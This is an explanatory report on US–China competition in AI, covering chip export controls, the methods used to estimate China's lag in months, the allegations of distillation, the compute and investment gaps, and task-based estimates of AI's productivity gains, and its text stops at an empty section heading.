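# Competition in AI between leading powers and the prospects for agreeing on safety

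## The competition, the two questions and the basic terms

The United States and China compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), to control the machines that run it, and to turn it into economic and military strength. Each government also fears harm from AI itself, and the two have held official talks about that danger since September 2026.

The US and China clashed over AI and held talks about it through the autumn of 2026. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on a large scale, which Beijing called "groundless". On September 20 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).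 Within a week Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for such incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese announcement. Berkowitz (2026) covered the American one in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* and cautioned that it was unclear which incidents would call for an alert.

Both governments kept tightening controls. In October Chinese ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026). In November the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, which had been a loophole in the ban on selling such chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block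 China from indirect access* (2026). Trump and Xi met again that week, and Bessent announced that they wanted a human involved in any decision to launch a major military operation.

The idea of AI as a contest between states is about a decade old. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which set 2030 as the date by which China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The United States had long aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in the chips behind AI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, said that was not enough and called for as large a lead as possible. In October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and heads of government began to follow a subject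 they had left to specialists. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at reasoning, and that July the Trump administration titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

### The basic terms

- Frontier model: one of the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time. "General" means that the same model can write software, answer legal questions or look for weaknesses in a computer network. A model drops out of the group when better ones overtake it.
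- Compute: the calculating power that developers use to train or run AI. Analysts count it in operations or in chips, and often convert all chips into equivalents of the H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022.
- Lead and lag: how far one country's AI is ahead of another's, or behind it, in months unless another measure is named.
- Open-weight model: a model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run it. The developer cannot take it back. The owner of a closed model, which customers reach over the internet, can cut them off.
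- Distillation: training one model on the outputs of another, which copies part of its ability. A developer sends the stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Even the American accusation, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts the technique as legitimate in research. The agencies object to companies that use it through disguised access, and against the terms of use, to extract what American developers keep to themselves.
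- General-purpose technology: a technology, such as electricity, that keeps improving and finds uses across the whole economy.
- Diffusion: the spread of a technology through firms, sectors and countries after its invention.
- Total factor productivity: output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of technical progress.
- Guardrail: an agreed limit, duty or procedure meant to reduce the danger from AI. A duty to report accidents is a guardrail, and so is a ceiling on the compute that a developer may use for training.
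- Arms control: agreements by which rivals limit the number, kind, placing or use of weapons, often with some means of checking. Export controls do not count, since one country imposes them on another.

Economists cannot observe total factor productivity directly, so they calculate it from output, capital and labour. They commonly write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is the share of income that goes to capital (often about a third) and A is total factor productivity. Growth in A is output growth minus both α times the growth of capital and 1−α times the growth of labour. If output and capital both grow by 3 per cent in a year and labour does not grow, total factor productivity has grown by about 2 per cent. Data centres are capital, so a country that builds many of them raises K and therefore output, but AI raises A only when it makes firms better at their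 work.

### Who competes

*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, places the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), credits American developers with 50 models and Chinese developers with 30. The two countries have different strengths. About 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 per cent for American ones, according to *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), an essay from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The same essay puts private investment in AI in 2024 at 109 billion dollars in the United States and 9.3 billion in China. That comparison overstates the American lead in investment because it leaves out the Chinese state, which spent an estimated 900 billion dollars over a decade on AI, quantum technology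 and biotechnology together.

Neither government acts as a single body. In Washington, the Commerce Department licenses chip exports, while the Treasury has led the talks with Beijing. In November, Bessent publicly faulted the Commerce Department for acting late against a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reported that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to protect relations with Beijing. China's leaders aim to double output per head between 2020 and 2035, which the Council on Foreign Relations estimates will require growth of nearly 4.2 per cent a year from 2026 on. Because the workforce is shrinking, most of that growth has to come from productivity gains, and the leadership is counting on AI for a good part of them.

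Companies rather than government ministries build the models. The leading American laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep the parameters of their best models secret. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among the leading Chinese developers, and much of what they have released is open-weight. The companies' interests only partly overlap with those of their governments. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, a restriction the government later lifted. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, saw the private sector's absence from the proposed alert system as a gap, and expected companies on both sides to keep seeking an advantage whatever the diplomats agreed.

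Chip makers have their own interests in the competition. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026), the institute that publishes the AI Index. Nvidia would gain from selling more chips in China, and the US government has to weigh that revenue against security. The company also depends on China for critical minerals. Its main Chinese rival, Huawei, supplies a small but growing share of the world's compute.

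Nvidia designs chips and leaves the making of them to others, which is how several smaller economies come to matter so much:

- Taiwan: the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip. Some Taiwanese policymakers speak of a "silicon shield", on the theory that China would not risk the supply by attacking and that the United States could not let China take it. TSMC has committed 165 billion dollars to plants in Arizona, yet forecasters expect the American share of leading-edge production to reach only about 28 per cent by 2032.
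- The Netherlands and Japan: the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese firms make roughly 90 per cent of certain light-sensitive coatings and high-performance polymers that chip plants need.
- The Gulf states: Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates offer land, energy and state money for data centres. The war with Iran in 2026 exposed the weak point of that offer, since Iran's efforts to block the Strait of Hormuz raised energy costs and threatened supplies of Qatari helium, which chip plants use for cooling.
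- The European Union: it expects to gain mostly by applying AI in industry and health care, and it hopes to shape the rules and standards that others follow.
- Britain: its private AI investment was 4.5 billion dollars in 2024, about half of China's. It has had more influence on safety. It hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, where both the United States and China signed the declaration, and it runs a government institute that tests frontier models.
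- India: it has skilled workers, a great deal of data and a national system of digital identity and payments, but few data centres and an electricity network in need of investment.

None of these countries could overtake the two leaders soon, but several could slow one of them down. The US government has relied on this, and some members of Congress want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

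### Four meanings of winning

According to Berkowitz, Trump has put beating China above everything else in AI. It is less clear what would count as beating China, because politicians and analysts use "winning" to mean at least four different things.

One way to lead in AI is to have the best model. By this standard the United States is narrowly ahead. Lim and Kok describe China as slightly behind at the cutting edge, and the 2026 AI Index found that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had largely closed. Such a lead is hard to keep because every new release can change the order.

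Another is having the most compute, and here the American advantage is far wider. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China 15 per cent. A separate Epoch AI count, which does not capture every owner of chips, found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The first figure measures where chips are and the second who owns them, which can differ because an American company may put its chips in Malaysia, and a Chinese one may rent them there. World capacity has also grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, even a dominant stock of chips today will be a small part of the total in three years. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States,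 which gives it an advantage in later rounds of the competition.

Winning can also mean having the widest use, which changes the ranking again. Microsoft estimated that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, and the United States ranked twenty-fourth. Use abroad matters separately because it brings revenue and gives a country's companies influence over standards. The research organisation RAND, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, found that American chatbots and similar services received 93 per cent of visits to the major American and Chinese sites in August 2025. The Chinese share had jumped to 13 per cent within two months of the release of R1 before settling at around 6. Visit counts understate China's reach because they miss firms that download open-weight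 Chinese models and run them on their own computers.

Military advantage is the hardest of the four to observe. Armed forces do not publish their results, and a better model helps them only once they have built it into weapons, planning or intelligence work and trained people to use it. Cyber operations come closest to an exception, because the model itself carries out much of the operation. Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

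A country can therefore win in one sense and lose in another. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has no model that matches the American or Chinese leaders, but it uses AI more widely than the United States does. The difference matters to negotiators because a ceiling on the training of new frontier models would do much more harm to a government that wants the best model than to one that mainly wants its factories and hospitals to use existing models.

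### The two questions and how they connect

Does a lead in AI bring a lasting advantage in productivity and growth? Do the rivals have enough shared interest to agree on safety limits and keep to them? The answer to the first question affects the answer to the second, because a government that agrees to slow down risks losing whatever advantage a lead brings.

In an invented example, two powers, each with a yearly output of 100, are considering the same limit on training. Accepting it would lower either power's chance of holding the lead by 20 percentage points. It would also remove a 1 per cent chance of an AI disaster that would cost a full year's output, an expected benefit of 1.

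The sceptical power expects a lead to add 0.2 to its output each year for two years, after which the rival catches up. The lead is therefore worth 0.4. The limit lowers its chance of leading by 20 percentage points, which reduces its expected gain by 0.08, so it should sign. The ambitious power expects the leader to stay ahead permanently and gain 2 every year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, that lead is worth about 67 today, and the same limit reduces its expected gain by about 13. It should therefore refuse, even though it faces the same danger as the sceptical power and holds the same beliefs about it.

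A larger danger can reverse the result. If the disaster would end the country's output permanently, the loss is about 3,300 at the same discount rate, and removing a 1 per cent chance of it is worth 33. Even the ambitious power then does better to sign. So a government that believes in permanent dominance may still accept limits, but only against dangers it regards as catastrophic.

Fear, as well as ambition, can raise the stakes. A government with no wish to dominate may still race if it thinks its rival's dominance would be intolerable, because it must then weigh the harm of losing as well as the gain from winning. In a September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". George Chen, a consultant, told Lim and Kok that China regards the American "zero sum" view of the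 contest as the main problem.

The 20 points in the example are not fixed either. If both powers keep a limit, their relative positions may barely change, but if only one does, the other could take the lead, so the loss depends on how far each can trust or check its rival. It also depends on the type of guardrail. A ceiling on compute would affect a lead directly, while reporting an accident takes little away from it, and Bessent said the understanding on human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

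## Measuring a lead in AI and what widens or closes it

Analysts usually measure the American lead over China in months. They give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and count the months since the United States first had a model that scored as high as China's best model does today. Most such estimates from 2026 fall between four and eight months, though some measures show hardly any gap.

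### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program or a person can mark. A single benchmark is a poor measure of distance, because once it becomes too easy all good models bunch together near 100 per cent. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats models as pupils and tasks as exam questions of varying difficulty. In the simplest version, model i has an ability θᵢ, task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

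p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results. This lets analysts compare two models that took partly different tests.

Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese score on a given day and counting the time since the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one. It treats scores within one point as equal. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and no American model clearly beat it until 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. The American leader was therefore last at or below Kimi's level on 17 November, so the lag was five months.

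That figure is imprecise because Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.6's score anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score were at the bottom of that range and all the others stayed the same, the match would fall just before the release of GPT-5, and the lag would be over eight months. The lag grows by a day every day until the next good Chinese model appears, so an average over a year or two is more informative than the figure on a release day. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the average was seven months. The longest gap was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it. The shortest was four months.

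A five-month lag means that the United States was at China's present level five months ago, but China may need more or less time than that to reach the present US level. Suppose the gap is 6 points, the leader gains 18 points a year and the follower gains 12. The leader was at the follower's level four months ago, but the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), forecasts how long Chinese models will need to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. It estimates the model's ECI score at 161 and projects that, on the current trend, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a likely range of about 9 to 14 months.

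### The estimates of 2026

The US government makes its own estimate of the lead through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighting the five fields equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving.

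CAISI repeated the exercise for a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model on cyber tasks for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The table compares their results with Epoch AI's long-run average and with two calculations by scaling01 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. One calculation uses Epoch AI's scale, and the other uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

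| Estimate | Chinese model | American model at the same level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best on each day, 2023–2025 | Varies | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, cyber only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's scale | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
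| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Stanford's 2026 AI Index gives the gap as a percentage instead. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Business Today (2026). The previous edition took this comparison from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers and the votes are turned into chess-style ratings. Leading models are rated roughly 1,500, so on that scale 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American answer in about 56 comparisons out of 100. Most users would barely notice such a difference. However, the ratings are a poor measure of performance on hard tasks, because few voters set them.

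Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting these percentages into months requires the leader's past scores on the same scale.

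### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models two months old, but CAISI's tests put it level with one eight months old. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 were close on well-known public tests. On a set of graduate science questions, for example, V4 Pro answered 90 per cent correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 96 per cent. The gap was wider on PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private, in which the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

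CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and *How far behind are open models?*, a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. The gap is probably wider on private benchmarks because developers train towards the tests that customers and journalists look at.

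The same problem explains the disagreement over Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the newest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyber security, biology or chemistry. A joint test by the British and American institutes, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found Kimi K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the latest American models. Kimi K3 was therefore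 close to the frontier in some kinds of programming and several months behind in other fields, including cyber security, which worries security agencies most.

Unreleased models are another source of disagreement. Estimates of the lag normally compare public releases, but Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and the general public did not get it. In scaling01's view, Kimi K3 seemed to catch up partly because American laboratories were holding back their strongest models. Chinese developers may also hold models back, but probably less than American ones, since they gain customers and attention by releasing quickly. OpenAI has also released GPT-6 since July, so the estimates in the table do not describe the position at the end of 2026.

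Cost changes the ranking again. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A company that needs a million routine documents processed may get more for its money from a model that is months behind. But the best model may be the only one that can find an unknown weakness in a well-defended network.

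### What each country brings to the competition

The gap is widest in compute. The count of chip clusters from May 2025 implies that the United States had about five times as much compute as China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one that November. Differences between companies are as large. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Developers use most of their compute for experiments, so a company with less compute can test fewer ideas and train only smaller models.

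China's chip plants lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML makes, so they print fine circuits with older equipment, which costs more and produces more defective chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, but even that would leave China far behind. Chinese production also depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and few companies can make it.

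Abundant electricity partly makes up for weaker chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a Huawei system that links 384 chips had nearly twice the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system but used about four times the electricity. China has enough electricity to accept that. American developers have better chips but often wait for a connection to the grid. Electricity could therefore limit American growth later, while China is limited first by its shortage of chips.

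Caixin Global reported that the 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure. Chinese companies can raise money too. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, yet its market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

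The United States and China are closest in researchers. Chinese institutions account for 41 per cent of the most important AI papers, and slightly more of the top researchers work for Chinese organisations than for American ones. But American companies pay more. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the lower cost of living in China. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions also stay there, an advantage that a stricter American visa policy could reduce.

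### Export controls on chips

The US export rules of October 2022 covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing power and one on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the rest, which blocked sales of both chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast memory but much less processing power, making it weak for training but good for running finished models. In December 2024 the department also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

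The Trump administration changed its policy on chip exports to China several times. In April 2025 it required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip there, which in effect ended sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Few orders followed. Beijing had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, and it also limited purchases of the H200, partly to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers.

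Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The rule that restricts this came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists three main changes:

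- Remote access: exporters need a licence for advanced chips that go into a data centre if it provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the data centre stands.
- Five more countries: exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter has to report the sale.
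- Chip plants: a plant that makes a chip for an unapproved designer now has fewer ways to show that it is not a restricted AI chip.

The last change addresses an old weakness that let Huawei obtain chips made by TSMC through an intermediary, part of what Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, called TSMC's "secret pipeline to China". The effect of the rule on renting will depend on how strictly officials interpret "significant". The rule took effect on 19 November, so it did not affect the Chinese models of 2026.

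### Copying, published models and falling costs

Distillation lets a developer obtain some of a stronger model's ability without buying the compute that produced it. Once it has collected the stronger model's answers, it discards the poor ones, for example programs that do not run, and trains its own model to reproduce the rest one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If x is the question and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the answer, training adjusts the model to reduce

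L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

which is small when the new model gives a high probability to each token that the stronger one wrote. Answers that show their working are especially useful, because the new model learns the steps as well as the result. Fear of copying is probably why Google began to hide the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

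DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family by training them on R1's output. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a set of graduate science questions. After distillation, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this training, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI concluded that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold, though it admits the evidence is patchy. A model also needs practice by trial and error to reason well, and a company cannot copy a model that its owner keeps private.

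On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described shared premium subscriptions, resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide a customer's location, and software that switches to another route when an American company blocks one. The agencies believe this copying is the core of the companies' strategy and greatly shortens their development times. China rejected the accusation as groundless.

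Anthropic had made similar accusations against three of the companies earlier in the year, so the agencies are not the only ones to allege copying. The agencies' claim that copying is the core of Chinese development is harder to accept, because Chinese companies still spend heavily on their own experiments, which they would not need if copying were enough. Interconnects described Kimi K3 as the work of a laboratory that was good at the known tasks of data, algorithms and scale. Copying alone can narrow the gap but cannot produce a Chinese lead, because it keeps a follower behind its source.

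tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part and a part that depends on the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. If American companies slowed down, the second part would slow too, because there would be less to copy. The lag measured today would then understate the time that the United States could afford to lose. How large each part is remains unknown.

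Ideas also spread without copying. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. A follower already knows that such a model can be built, and often roughly how. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

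Open-weight release spreads ability still more widely, since users get the model itself. Nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight, and from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. In cyber security, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7 months, while earlier open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10. American companies can study these models too, so they also benefit from their publication. Companies can also stop publishing their models, and Alibaba has begun to keep more of its models closed.

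Costs fall for leaders and followers alike. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls tenfold a year, a user with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford as much work at today's level in a year as the leader can now. The leader will have advanced by then, so falling costs do not close the lead. But they put any fixed level of ability within many more people's reach, including a level that makes a model dangerous.

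### Whether the controls preserve the lead

Supporters of chip controls can point to the compute gap. The controls limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve, though they have not stopped China from building good models. Heim argued in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones on benchmarks and that this would matter less than America's larger stock of chips. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI suggested in early 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American AI might be widening. Compute may also matter more in future, because a company with more chips can use more AI systems to do its own research.

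Critics answer that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to use chips more efficiently and gave Huawei a protected market. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Nvidia has an interest in that argument, but Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 supports it, because a government that mainly wanted American chips would have allowed the purchases. Large Chinese orders to Huawei pay for better chips and for the software that developers need to use them.

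However, China's policy of self-reliance predates the controls. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 rules, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway. The narrowing of the model gap since 2024 also doesn't prove that the controls failed. Chinese developers had H800s for a year, rented chips abroad and acquired smuggled ones, and no one knows how far behind they would be if the rules had been tight from the start.

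Both sides may be right about different periods. Epoch AI judged in an April 2026 essay that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because China cannot expand its chip production fast enough, but that the longer run was much less certain. The November rule should provide better evidence if officials enforce it. If Chinese developers then fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, rented American chips were probably important to them. If they keep pace, the remaining explanations are better Chinese chips, more efficient methods and copying. Chip export controls can do little about the last two.

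## Estimating what a lead adds to productivity and growth

Most forecasts of AI's economic effect measure the gain from using it, which a country that is behind can share. A hospital that uses AI to write up consultations saves the same hours whichever country built the model. The gain from leading is what the leader gets on top of that: profits from selling AI abroad, a few months in which only its firms have the best models, and some power over countries that depend on its supply. This gain depends on how useful AI is, because having a technology eight months early is worth little if the technology adds little.

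### The task-based calculation

Many forecasters use a formula that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied to AI in 2024. It treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or answering a complaint. AI makes some of them cheaper, and the economy saves in proportion to what it spends on them:

gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

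Acemoglu estimated that over ten years AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks and cut their cost by 14.4 per cent on average. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent. For example, a firm with costs of $1,000 a day would use AI for $46 worth of work and save about $6.60.

Both inputs are products of other estimates, which Cunningham (2025) traced in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. One study suggested that language models could help with 20 per cent of US tasks, and another that firms could profitably automate 23 per cent of those within a decade, which gives 4.6 per cent of all tasks. In early experiments, AI saved about 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 per cent of the value of the work, so the total saving is 14.4 per cent. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.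 Allowing for harder ones, he put the productivity gain below 0.53 per cent.

Output should grow somewhat more than total factor productivity, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to buy more machines. If capital grows at the same rate as output and earns a third of income, a 1 per cent gain in total factor productivity raises output by about 1.5 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, lists Acemoglu's estimate of the gain in GDP as 0.9 to 1.6 per cent over ten years.

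### Which inputs have changed

In 2024 Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the formula Acemoglu used and got ten times his result. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two estimates. Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI could help with 60 per cent of tasks, that half of those would be profitable to automate, and that labour costs would fall by 40 per cent on the automated tasks. None of these figures is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them, so the estimated productivity gain is 6.8 per cent over ten years.

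Acemoglu's 20 per cent now looks too low, because it describes what language models could help with in 2023, when they mostly answered questions. The Council of Economic Advisers cites measurements in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months for six years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reports that the tasks newer models can manage have continued to get longer.

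The case for raising the 23 per cent is at least as strong, because that figure depends on the cost of automation. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance falls ninefold or more each year. But firms do not automate a task as soon as it becomes cheap to do so. Fewer than 4 per cent of US firms used AI to produce goods and services in 2023, and about 10 per cent did in September 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18 per cent at the end of 2025, though differences in what the surveys count probably explain part of such a large jump. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all.

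The saving per task is the least certain input. An assistant that drafts a letter saves part of an employee's time, while an agent that finishes the whole job can save nearly all of it, minus the time needed to check the result. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes cost savings that work out at 26, 36 or 55 per cent per task in its three scenarios. Only the lowest is close to Acemoglu's 27 per cent.

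Even large revisions to Acemoglu's estimates produce only moderate growth. If AI could help with 40 per cent of tasks and firms found 46 per cent of those profitable to automate, both double his figures, the gain would quadruple to 2.7 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu himself now expects more disruption than his 2024 numbers suggest. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. That is hard to reconcile with his 2024 estimate that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks.

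The formula also leaves out new products and faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises him for dismissing research in a sentence when it may be the most important channel. Korinek and colleagues include faster research in their model and find that it raises labour productivity by less than 1 per cent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research also needs physical work that AI does not speed up. They think this is probably a lower bound, because their model omits some ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

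### Why forecasts range from almost nothing to 30 per cent a year

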